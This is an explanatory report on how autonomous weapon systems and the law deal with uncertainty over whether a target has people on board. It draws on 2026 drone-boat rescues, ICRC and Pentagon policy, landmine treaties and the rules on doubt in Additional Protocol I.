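# Uncertainty about whether a human is present in AI targeting decisions

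## What it means to be unsure whether a target has people on board

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use these weapons, mostly against objects such as missiles, drones, radars, vehicles and ships. Some of those objects have people inside, and the weapon's sensors may not detect them. A fast-moving radar return, for example, can come from a missile or from an aircraft with a pilot in it. The problem is how the system should reason when it cannot tell the two apart, and what the people who build and activate it should have it do in the meantime.

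Part of the difficulty is that "uncrewed" has two meanings. In the strict sense, a vehicle, vessel or aircraft is crewed if at least one person is on board at the moment in question, and uncrewed otherwise. The person need not be driving, so a passenger or a wounded soldier on a stretcher counts, but someone operating the platform remotely does not. In everyday usage, people call a boat uncrewed because it can run without a crew, even when it is carrying people. Twice in 2026, a US drone boat pulled American aircrew out of the sea off Oman. While they were on board, the boat was crewed in the strict sense but uncrewed in the everyday sense.

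### Weapons that pick their own targets

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (October 2025, since updated), describes how these weapons operate. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. When the readings match a stored description, called the target profile, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it has accepted a profile, an area and a period of time, but has not picked out a particular object and usually will not know in advance what the weapon will hit, or exactly when.

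A weapon can fit this description without artificial intelligence, as does a mine that explodes under the weight of a vehicle. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this broad understanding the "standard view" and also find it in the US Defense Department's definition, which covers even systems that a supervising operator can override. They point out that the standard view includes landmines, missile interceptors, and missiles that home in on radar emissions, some of them decades old. Other definitions have been far narrower. In 2017 the British defence ministry used the word "autonomous" only for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

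This year a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. It resembles the American definition but adds that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think the addition doesn't narrow the definition much, because a weapon meant only for equipment can also kill, for example when debris lands on an inhabited area. A more direct example would be a strike that kills someone inside the equipment. If lethality depends on what happens to people, whether a strike on a machine is lethal can depend on whether anyone was inside.

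Weapon systems in service differ considerably in how likely they are to encounter a target that may or may not have people on board. Close-in weapon systems on warships shoot down incoming missiles in the last seconds of flight. Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles against rockets and anti-tank missiles in a similar way. Loitering munitions fly over an area until they find something to strike, and some select the target themselves. Enemy radars are a typical target. The ICRC reports that armed forces mostly confine autonomous weapons to missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, in places without civilians, and that a human supervisor can intervene in almost every case. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries develop offensive loitering munitions and widen the range of targets.

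A ship's close-in gun is meant to shoot down missiles, which carry no people, so the worry is that it might fire on something else that matches its target profile, such as an aircraft on the wrong heading. When a weapon is aimed at ships or vehicles, the intended target itself may have people on board. A warship normally has a crew, and a truck may or may not have anyone in the cab when the weapon arrives.

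### Three questions that people run together

It helps to ask separately whether a potential target has anyone on board, whether it is civilian or military, and whether it belongs to a friend or an enemy. A target can be empty, military or hostile without being all three, but a person who thinks mainly about missiles can easily treat these as a single property, because an incoming anti-ship missile is all three.

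| Object | Is anyone on board? | Civilian or military? | Friend or enemy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in service | Yes, often hundreds of people | Civilian | Could belong to any country, including a neutral one |
| Crewed fighter | Yes, usually one or two | Military | Either |
| Hobby drone | No | Civilian, unless someone puts it to military use | Could belong to anyone |
| Attack drone | No | Military | Either |
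| Civilian truck that an army has borrowed to move soldiers | Yes | Military for as long as it serves that use | Either |

Whether a target has people on board is a separate question from whether it is military. An airliner and a fighter jet both carry people, but only the fighter is military. An attack drone is also military but has no pilot on board. Knowing that a drone is empty does not tell us whether it is a hobbyist's camera or a weapon or, if it is a weapon, whose it is.

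Each question also has its own vocabulary. The civilian-or-military question depends on whether the target is a military objective, an object that may lawfully be attacked because it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships generally qualify by their nature, according to the ICRC. The borrowed truck qualifies only by its use, and only while that use lasts. Under the presumption of civilian status, the law treats certain persons and objects as civilian when there is doubt. The friend-or-enemy question relies on cooperative identification, which uses a signal sent by the platform itself, such as a transponder reply. A reply can show whose aircraft it is without showing how many people are aboard, and the absence of a reply doesn't establish either.

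A target profile may fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians even where the difference matters most. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing in trucks of a similar shape could also trigger it. Even a perfect occupancy detector would not help, because both trucks are full of people and the detector could not tell who they are.

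Whether anyone is on board matters for at least two reasons, even though the legal test is military status and a crewed enemy fighter is generally a lawful target. First, occupancy affects how much harm results from getting the other two questions wrong. Attacking a hobby drone mistaken for an attack drone destroys equipment, while attacking an airliner mistaken for a bomber kills everyone on board. Second, people can change their legal position in ways that machines cannot. A soldier can be wounded or surrender, and the ICRC notes that a person may go from lawful target to protected within seconds. The occupancy question does not replace the legal one, but a weapon that ignores it cannot take into account how much harm its mistakes would do.

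### Two ways to be wrong

A system that judges whether a platform is crewed can make two errors. This report treats "a person is present" as the positive finding, so a false negative means judging a platform uncrewed when a person is on board, and a false positive means judging it crewed when nobody is. Engineers who build threat detectors often treat "threat" as the positive finding, which can reverse the labels. A low false-positive rate quoted for a sensor may therefore refer to what this report calls false negatives.

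The two errors harm different people. A false negative that leads a weapon to fire harms the person on board, usually fatally, while a false positive that leads it to hold fire harms the people it was defending. If a ship's gun mistakes an incoming missile for a piloted aircraft and doesn't fire, the missile hits the ship and its sailors. The same error does much less harm when a loitering munition is hunting vehicles. An empty truck drives on, and the harm comes later and is spread more thinly among the soldiers who must deal with whatever it delivers. Because the harm from a false positive can range from a wasted hour to the loss of a ship, no fixed ratio describes how the two errors compare.

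The people at risk also have unequal say in how readily the gun fires. The officers who decide this are on the same side as the sailors behind the gun and may be aboard the same ship, while nobody represents the stranger in the approaching aircraft. For that reason alone, one would expect settings to drift towards avoiding false positives. Apart from law and conscience, the main pressure in the other direction is that the stranger is sometimes a friendly pilot.

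Systems that classify objects often produce a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and four terms help in reading it. The base rate is the share of all objects at a given place and time that are crewed, before considering any sensor reading. It is close to 100% on a civil air route and close to zero in a missile salvo. It could not have been close to either figure in the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service count of 81 American planes and helicopters damaged or destroyed by 5 October, including many drones as well as crewed fighters, tankers and helicopters. The count doesn't give a base rate because it covers only damaged or destroyed aircraft, but it does show that both crewed and uncrewed aircraft were flying in the war.

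A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches observed frequency, so that about 90% of the cases it gives 90% confidence turn out to be true. A system that is well calibrated on its test data can lose that property in the field because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use. A system can also abstain, which means that it declines to classify or act, usually with referral to a human or a further look. Abstaining is risky when a missile is seconds away, because waiting for a second opinion then has the same practical effect as deciding not to fire.

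### Drone boats and robots with passengers

Around 3 a.m. local time on 9 June 2026, a US Army Apache helicopter with two people aboard went down near the coast of Oman. A US Navy drone boat found them. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes a military spokesman as saying that the boat picked the two up and took them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. The rescue took about two hours. The boat was a Corsair, a 24-foot vessel made by the Texas company Saronic that can carry 1,000 pounds, well over the weight of two aircrew.

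The Navy did not have the boat there to carry people. In AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, calls the drone's role a surprise because such boats do surveillance and are not necessarily equipped for search and rescue. An operator steered it remotely. Saronic had advertised this type of boat partly on its having no people aboard. In a January trial, it met conditions that "could not have been endured by a human operator", and the company concluded that it could loiter at sea for more than 50 days.

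On 4 December, a Corsair drone boat picked up the pilot of a single-seat F-16, who had ejected near the coast of Oman after another American aircraft shot the F-16 down by mistake. Air Force rescue helicopters then took over, according to Gordon (2026) in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*. Novelly and Demarest (2026), in *U.S. F-16 goes down near Hormuz, pilot rescued by drone boat*, also count this as the second such rescue of the war.

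Suppose a Corsair spends 50 days at sea and performs one rescue like June's, with someone on board for at most two of those 1,200 hours. The rule "a Corsair is empty" would be right more than 99.8% of the time, and a system that reported 99.8% confidence would be well calibrated over the whole patrol. But all of its errors would fall in the hours when a person was on board. Rescues follow crashes and shootdowns, so a drone boat in a war zone is most likely to have someone in it when there is shooting nearby. A base rate taken over quiet weeks of patrol would therefore understate the chance that a boat near a burning wreck is carrying someone.

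The day before the December rescue, a US military aircraft destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz. It was the second such strike in a week, by Central Command's account in Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines* (2026). The shipping news site gCaptain carried the same announcement in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (Schuler, 2026). There is no report of anyone on board, and there is a strong case that a boat laying mines is a military target whoever is in it. But suppose an Iranian weapon had carried a profile for small American drone boats because its designers reasoned that such boats are always empty. They might well have been right on 3 December, but on 4 December the weapon could have killed a rescued pilot who had already been shot down that day (the legal protection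 of people in that position is a separate matter).

Drone boats carry passengers so rarely that it still makes the news, but the practice has gone further on land. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. That total combines supply, evacuation and combat missions. Some robots specialize in evacuation, such as the MAUL, which Thomas (2026) profiles in *CASEVAC on the frontline*. Others switch between carrying cargo and carrying people. Mukhina (2026), in *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*, describes a robot that normally hauls ammunition and supplies to the front, but that a Ukrainian brigade sent to bring out civilians after a Russian drone hit their house. A car-sized model that reached Ukraine's National Guard this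 autumn can haul 1.5 tons or carry three wounded soldiers at once, with no crew, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger*.

These journeys can be long and dangerous. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a wounded soldier who rode a ground robot for 14 km this autumn, and *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that robots evacuating the wounded come under Russian drone and artillery fire. An attacker who mistook one of these robots for a supply carrier would be making a false negative, which would be understandable because the same machine may have carried supplies that morning.

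Military planners call a platform "optionally crewed" if it can operate with or without people on board, so its type does not settle whether it is occupied. The definition covers the ammunition robot and the Corsair, although the term suggests something more special, like the few aircraft types that fly both with and without pilots. A platform built to carry a crew can also be empty. The F-16 that crashed on 4 December had a pilot when it took off, but it was empty when it fell towards the water after the pilot ejected. Without any change in design, the fighter had become uncrewed and the drone boat crewed within a single day.

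A target's design settles whether anyone is aboard when it physically rules people out, as with an anti-ship missile or a quadcopter that weighs a few kilograms. For anything large enough to carry a person, the type indicates little more than how often such targets are occupied. "Uncrewed" usually describes the design, and someone may still be aboard at a given moment. The ICRC already treats an object's military status as tied to a particular time, and argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must allow for every foreseeable change between activation and strike. Occupancy can change faster than military status, in the time it takes to pull someone aboard a boat. Since June 2026, it has been hard to call a passenger on a drone boat unforeseeable.

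## Rules that let autonomous weapons attack machines but not people

Restricting what autonomous weapons may attack is one way to handle doubt about who is on board. Over the past twenty years, an American naval engineer, a British disarmament group and the ICRC have each proposed a version of a rule that lets a weapon attack machines by itself but not target people. The rule is clear for an incoming missile and for a soldier on foot. It does little to protect a soldier in a tank, because the weapon is allowed to attack the tank, which may kill the soldier.

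### Canning's bow, arrow and archer

The idea goes back at least to John Canning's *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides from 2006. To avoid killing anyone by accident, the military kept a human operator in control of firing for every armed uncrewed system. Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, thought the cost of tying an operator to each machine would rule out using them in large numbers.

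His solution was to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". An armed robot would find and destroy enemy weapons by itself, and a remote operator would take over whenever the target was a person. The robot would first warn enemy soldiers that it was about to attack their weapon, and might use non-lethal devices to drive them away from it. They would die if they kept using the weapon instead of abandoning it.

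Canning did not think the law required any of this. He quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations the military could legally target either a gun or the person holding it. Canning chose the narrower set of targets because he expected fewer political and legal objections. He also thought needless destruction makes a lasting peace harder to secure.

Canning listed as precedents five American weapon systems that he said went after "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". The Patriot air defence system fits that description when it intercepts a missile, but two of the others fit it badly. The CAPTOR sea mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, detected submarines by sound and launched a torpedo at them. An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile searched an area of sea until it found a ship. Submarines and warships have crews who cannot simply leave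 them, and an attack on a submarine could kill everyone on board. Canning acknowledged that people might still die as a "secondary consequence" of an attack on the weapon.

An attack "aimed at an object" can therefore mean several things. The target profile may describe a machine without anyone having considered who might be inside. The people who activate the weapon may know or expect that the object has people inside, as with a warship, or they may have good reason to think it is empty, as with an incoming missile. The weapon may behave identically in all these cases, so any difference in how a rule treats them must come from the rule's wording or from what people knew beforehand.

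### The case against targeting people

In November 2019, Maya Brehm wrote the policy note *Targeting People* for Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons. The note makes the ethical case, on several grounds, for a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people.

The most familiar argument for sparing people is that the weapon may kill the wrong person. The law protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them defenceless. Brehm doubted that anyone could turn these categories into sensor readings. Detecting a firearm, even in combination with clothing, height and gestures, would not establish that the person holding it was a lawful target.

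She was also wary of the usual remedy of clearing civilians out of the area where the weapon operates. Anyone who stays may then have to show that they are not a target, when the burden of proof should be on the attacker. Her deepest objection is that, even when the weapon kills a lawful target, nobody has considered that person at the time of the attack, and it may be impossible afterwards to give an adequate reason for choosing them.

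Some of these arguments apply better than others to people inside vehicles. Brehm worried that target profiles for people could discriminate by sex or race, but a tank looks the same on radar whoever drives it. The objection that nobody considers the individual applies fully, since a profile of a tank doesn't describe a person. The objection about the burden of proof also applies fully, because if a weapon treats small drone boats as empty by default, a rescued pilot aboard one has to find a way to show that it's occupied.

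Brehm criticised a German army paper from October 2019 for singling out weapons meant mainly for use against people and setting aside those meant for projectiles, aircraft, tanks or ships. She cited the ICRC's observation that weapons aimed at equipment can kill the people inside vehicles, ships and aircraft. She concluded that a ban on targeting people was not enough, and that many of her objections also applied to weapons aimed at objects. She thought such weapons might still be justifiable in limited circumstances, but did not specify which.

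### What the ICRC would allow

The ICRC's position paper asks states to adopt a treaty with two bans. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The treaty would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, meaning objects whose military character doesn't depend on their current use. It would also limit each weapon's operating time, area and number of strikes, keep it away from civilians, and require human supervision wherever feasible.

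The restriction to military objectives by nature is mainly meant to protect civilians. A tank will still be a military object when the weapon strikes, but a hotel that housed troops when the weapon was activated may have gone back to taking guests. Objects built for war are also easier to recognise. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and direction of an enemy submarine and is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship.

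But the ICRC's examples of such objects, including tanks, fighter jets and warships, usually have people in them. Another example, the armoured personnel carrier, is built to carry people. If the ICRC's other conditions were met, an autonomous weapon could destroy a carrier with ten soldiers inside but could not target those soldiers once they got out.

This result is defensible because a sensor can recognise an armoured vehicle far more reliably than it can tell a soldier from a farmer. The rule should therefore protect farmers, even though it does little for the soldiers in the vehicle. But the ICRC also makes arguments about soldiers that are harder to limit to people on foot. It points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender, that wounded people behave unpredictably, and that a weapon working from a general profile may not recognise that someone is surrendering or wounded.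 A tank crew can also be wounded or trying to surrender. Under the ICRC's proposal, their main protection is the human supervisor, who may notice something that the weapon cannot detect.

The restriction also excludes some empty targets. If an army fitted ordinary commercial trucks with remote controls and used them uncrewed to haul ammunition, the trucks would be military by use rather than by nature. The ICRC's rule would therefore bar autonomous weapons from attacking them, while still allowing attacks on a crewed tank beside them. This makes sense as protection for civilians, since another truck of the same model may be carrying a family, but the distinction between nature and use doesn't reliably separate crewed targets from empty ones.

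### The mine ban

Both Canning and the ICRC draw on the law of landmines, the closest existing model for a rule of this kind. States first restricted mines in a 1980 protocol, which they strengthened in 1996, and in 1997 most of them agreed to a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The treaty defines these as mines designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and it does not ban mines that a vehicle sets off.

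The legal test therefore depends on what sets off the mine, regardless of whom the explosion kills. A mine that needs the weight of a vehicle usually won't explode if a child steps on it, but it may kill everyone on a bus. Canning attributed the difference in international opinion to the danger that anti-personnel mines pose to nearby civilians, since they stay lethal for decades. That can't be the whole explanation, because an anti-vehicle mine can also lie in the ground for years. A better explanation is that far fewer things can set off an anti-vehicle mine than an anti-personnel mine, which almost anyone can set off.

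The ICRC finds the same preference in other treaties. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each one can detect and engage a "single target object". Legal commentators read "object" as referring to vehicles and equipment. The ICRC also notes that bans protecting people haven't stopped the development of similar weapons against equipment, such as anti-vehicle mines. A machines-only rule is therefore easier for armed forces to accept, though partly because it leaves them free to attack crewed vehicles.

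### What the Pentagon's directive means by "materiel"

American policy contains a similar rule in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's main document on autonomous weapons. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), allowed weapons with a human supervisor to defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These weapons could "select and engage targets, with the exception of selecting humans as targets", without special approval from senior officials. The equivalent passage in its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), refers to weapons that "select and engage materiel targets" and does not mention humans.

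Neither version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons bans those that select people. Such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, urged the department to limit its use of these waivers. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, calls the new version the first major policy update since then.

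It is unclear whether an aircraft with a pilot in it is a "materiel target". The 2023 directive relies on a separate military dictionary to define "materiel" and does not mention people inside it. In ordinary military usage the word means equipment, which includes fighter jets. The 2012 wording was slightly more open to argument, since a weapon aimed at a cockpit could be said to have selected a human. But Canning's slides describe the Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, as designed to engage fixed-wing aircraft as well as missiles. If the exception for human targets had covered pilots, one of the best-known defensive weapons in service would have needed special approval to engage piloted aircraft.

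The directive does distinguish between occupied and unoccupied platforms on the side that the weapon is defending. The 2012 exemption covered weapons defending "manned" installations and platforms. The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, which does not require the attack to be fast or massed. Breaking Defense reported that the change made armed robots easier to develop, as long as they targeted equipment and not personnel. If "materiel" includes crewed equipment, the Pentagon could develop, without the senior review, a weapon that protects a drone boat by firing on a crewed patrol boat. The weapon would still need a human supervisor, and the law of war would still apply.

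In 2026, a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggested clarifying what counts as a "specific target group", a set of targets that an operator selects together. The directive's examples are a flight of enemy aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of vessels, which would usually have people on board. A more basic question is whether "materiel" includes occupied objects, which an added sentence would settle.

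The table compares the rules across the three cases.

| Rule | Object, occupancy not considered | Object with people inside | Empty object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canning | Allowed if it is an enemy weapon | Allowed, with deaths as a secondary consequence | Allowed if it is an enemy weapon |
| Article 36 | Outside the ban on targeting people, but needs limits | Outside the ban, although many of the same objections apply | Outside the ban, but needs limits |
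| ICRC | Allowed if military by nature and the other limits are met | Allowed on the same terms, which include tanks and warships | Allowed on the same terms, which exclude a borrowed truck |
| 1997 mine ban | Outside the ban if a vehicle is the trigger | Outside the ban, even for a full bus | Outside the ban |
| Department of Defense | No senior review for supervised defence against "materiel" | Unclear, because the text does not mention occupied objects | No senior review for supervised defence |

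None of these rules expressly makes an attack on an occupied object harder to justify than an attack on an empty one.

### Why an empty target is different

The obvious reason to treat machines and people differently is that destroying an empty vehicle kills no occupants. Sparing occupants matters even when they would be lawful targets. Canning wanted enemy soldiers to have the chance to abandon their weapons and live, which a vehicle's crew has only if the weapon gives them time to get out. The people who activate the weapon can also accept less certainty about the target if the worst likely result is a destroyed drone.

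Shooting down an empty aircraft may also make a crisis easier to contain. In *Wargame of Drones*, published in 2022, MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals into crisis scenarios in which an adversary shot down one of their side's aircraft. Groups that lost a drone showed more restraint than those that lost an aircraft with a crew. His survey experiment and study of historical cases supported the same conclusion.

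Wargames involve few groups, and the players don't have to live with the wars they start, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. A real crisis offers some support for the result. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, then said that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people on board had been flying nearby, and that Iran could have shot it down too but had chosen not to.

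President Trump called off retaliatory strikes shortly before they were due to begin. He said he had been told to expect about 150 deaths, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone, and that a person on board would have made a big difference. He also said Iran had been wise not to shoot down the crewed plane. Both leaders' statements show that their governments expected the public to see a difference between an empty aircraft and one with 35 people in it. The statements don't prove why either side acted as it did, because both leaders had reasons to appear restrained.

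In both the wargames and the 2019 crisis, the side that lost the aircraft knew whether anyone had been on board. That will usually be true, because armed forces know where their own pilots are, but the side that fired may not know. If it shoots down a crewed aircraft believing it is a drone, the other side has still lost its crew and may respond accordingly. The calming effect depends on the aircraft being empty, so a system that wrongly classifies a crewed aircraft as empty can start the kind of crisis its designers hoped to avoid.

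Drones might also make incidents more frequent, though each would be less dangerous than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg notes that other researchers have found leaders more willing to start operations when they can send drones instead of risking their own people. Governments may also shoot down drones more often if they think doing so is fairly safe.

A rule that protected occupied vehicles would also give armies a reason to put people in them. If an enemy's autonomous weapons would attack an empty supply truck but not one with a driver, a commander could protect the cargo by putting a soldier in the cab, which would defeat the purpose of using an uncrewed truck. A rule that sent uncertain cases to a human operator would create a weaker incentive, because the operator could still order the attack.

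### Enemy soldiers are lawful targets

The main reply is that soldiers in a tank are lawful targets, so the law doesn't require a weapon to spare the tank just because they are inside. Nathan Wood, who wrote the paper on definitions with Lundgren, defends the legality of autonomous weapons more generally. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he argues that the duty to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets falls on the people who carry out an attack, so a weapon that makes mistakes is not automatically unlawful. Whether soldiers may use it depends on where they send it, who is likely to be there and what else they could use.

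Wood thinks that much of the task in a war between regular armies is recognising objects. Once a weapon has correctly identified an enemy tank, it may attack in most cases. An anti-tank weapon might also hit a bulldozer that resembles a tank, and he would have the commander weigh that risk against the importance of destroying the tanks. Whether anyone is driving the bulldozer affects this calculation, because the law requires attackers to count expected civilian deaths but not the deaths of enemy soldiers who are still able to fight.

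Wood also argues that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could lead to more deaths. He imagines an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside, and an attacker who can use either a guided bomb or a small autonomous drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The bomb would kill everyone in the building. The drone would kill the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five civilians, perhaps because it took a mop for a rifle. Wood concludes that the law would require the attacker to choose the drone.

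The example shows that a machines-only rule can lead to more deaths, because the rule would forbid the drone and allow the bomb. But the numbers are invented, and the attacker has only two options. Under Canning's scheme, a remote operator would control the drone and might recognise the mop. This requires a working radio link, so Wood's argument is strongest where the enemy can jam communications.

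His claim that weapons can easily recognise military objects is less convincing. He says that many systems avoid hard decisions because military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry identification equipment. Fighters at full speed do fly far faster, but military transports and tankers fly at about airliner speed, and some are converted airliners.

Wood accepts that the law protects soldiers who have clearly surrendered or can no longer defend themselves. He thinks machines can recognise some signs of surrender, such as raised hands, and notes that an aircraft can surrender by waggling its wings and a ship by lowering its flag. In a footnote, he says that surrendering vehicle crews present further but surmountable challenges. The duty to recognise wounded soldiers depends on what information an attacker can reasonably get. An infantryman in a trench can hear someone screaming,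 but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the pilot may lawfully act on less information.

This standard could favor autonomous weapons with poor sensors, because a weapon that cannot detect people would rarely have information that required holding fire. Wood responds that a weapon's limitations restrict where and when a commander may use it. The ICRC adds that if a feasible alternative to the autonomous weapon would reduce harm to civilians, the attacker may have to use it instead. This duty does less for a wounded tank crew, because it concerns harm to civilians.

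Wood's reply works against the claim that the law already forbids autonomous attacks on crewed military vehicles, but it is weaker against the view that states should choose to restrict them. Canning agreed that both the gun and the gunman could be lawful targets, but still proposed that machines should attack only the gun. Armed forces often hold their fire when they could lawfully shoot, and Iran said it had done so in 2019. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but that duty does not by itself require them to find out whether a military target is empty.

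### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, and Just Security blames much of the slow progress on disagreement over definitions. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC asked states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. The expert group's draft, known as the rolling text, was updated on 5 June 2026, and states scheduled the convention's review conference for November. The group's working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which states are still negotiating, addresses occupied objects only indirectly, by referring to loss of life. A definition only determines which weapons the rules cover, so treating occupied and empty targets differently would take a separate rule. That rule would also have to specify what a weapon should do when nobody knows whether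 a target is occupied.

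## Doubt about a target under the law of armed conflict

The main rules on doubtful targets in the law of armed conflict are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They concern doubt about whether a target is civilian. None of them specifies what an attacker should assume when nobody knows whether a target has people on board.

### What the protocol requires

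Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". The rule applies to a person the attacker already knows about, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether a person is present.

Article 52(3) applies only to objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is unclear whether the enemy is using such an object to contribute effectively to military action, "it shall be presumed not to be so used". The presumption would protect a fishing boat but not a tank. It is harder to say whether the presumption covers a radar contact that nobody can classify, because nobody knows what the object is normally used for.

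Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military objectives and that nothing else in the protocol forbids attacking them. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander may consider the danger of sending a patrol for a closer look, or another unit's need for the only surveillance drone. The duty is to make the effort, so an attacker who checked properly but still hit the wrong target has not necessarily broken the law.

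Proportionality is a separate requirement. Even when the target is military, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Only harm to civilians and civilian objects counts in this comparison.

The protocol also protects people who are out of action. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who has surrendered, is a captive, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. This applies to anyone the attacker recognises as out of action or who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. Article 42 forbids attacking aircrew as they parachute from an aircraft in distress. If they land in enemy-held territory, they must get a chance to surrender, unless they are plainly committing a hostile act. Paratroopers don't have this protection.

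The United States and Iran have signed the protocol but not ratified it. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, but states disagree about exactly what the customary versions require, and the rules on doubt have been among the most disputed.

### How much doubt is enough

The protocol doesn't define "doubt", and almost every real target involves some. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, compares the standards that governments and lawyers have proposed.

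| Who | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Seek more information even if there is "only slight doubt" |
| United Kingdom | Treat the target as civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a military objective |
| United States | An honest belief held in good faith, not "mere speculation" |

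The ICRC's 1987 standard has few defenders, since intelligence in war is rarely complete. Expert manuals mostly do not specify which standard applies. In the manual on air warfare, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same position hold fire.

Only the Norwegian standard converts easily into a number, and that number is low. If a well-calibrated system attacked every object to which it gave a 55% chance of being military, about 45 of every 100 attacks would hit something civilian. The Norwegian rule doesn't let a commander stop looking at 55% if a better look is feasible, but a standard written for an officer making one difficult decision can lead to many mistaken attacks when software applies it hundreds of times. An officer can act on "reasonable certainty" without saying what percentage it means, but if a machine fires when its confidence passes a threshold,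 somebody has to choose that threshold.

Sari thinks the certainty an attacker needs depends on how much the attack would achieve and how much harm a mistake would do, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. If that is right, whether a target is occupied matters even though it does not appear in the rules on doubt. Mistaking a crowded ferry for a troopship would be far worse than mistaking an empty barge for a military one, so the attacker should need to be more certain about the ferry.

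### The American reversal

Until 2023, the US Defense Department denied that any presumption existed. The December 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, the main legal guide for American forces, held that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The department worried that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and give fighters more reason to hide among civilians. Several law professors called the department's position a plain legal error.

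The July 2023 revision reversed the position. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information they have indicates a military objective. The presumption is a starting point for a good-faith judgement, and speculation is not enough to overcome it. In the manual's example, nobody may attack a person solely for being a man of military age. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* also notes a new subsection on verifying targets, whose first precaution is to review how accurate and reliable the supporting information is.

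Lawyers disagreed about how much the revision changed. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts from West Point, the Army lawyer Michael Meier welcomed the revision but thought it described what American forces already did. An Army field manual had already told soldiers and Marines to treat people and objects of doubtful status as civilian. Another contributor to the series objected that nobody had specified how much information it takes to overcome the presumption of civilian status. The contributor argued that telling jurors a defendant is presumed innocent likewise means little until they know what the prosecution has to prove. Lawfare pointed out that no authority or scholar claims that any doubt at all bars an attack, so the dispute is about how much doubt does.

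Unlike Article 52(3), the American presumption isn't limited to objects with a normal civilian use, so an unidentified radar contact starts out protected. But it can lose that protection fairly easily, since the available information only has to "indicate" that the contact is military.

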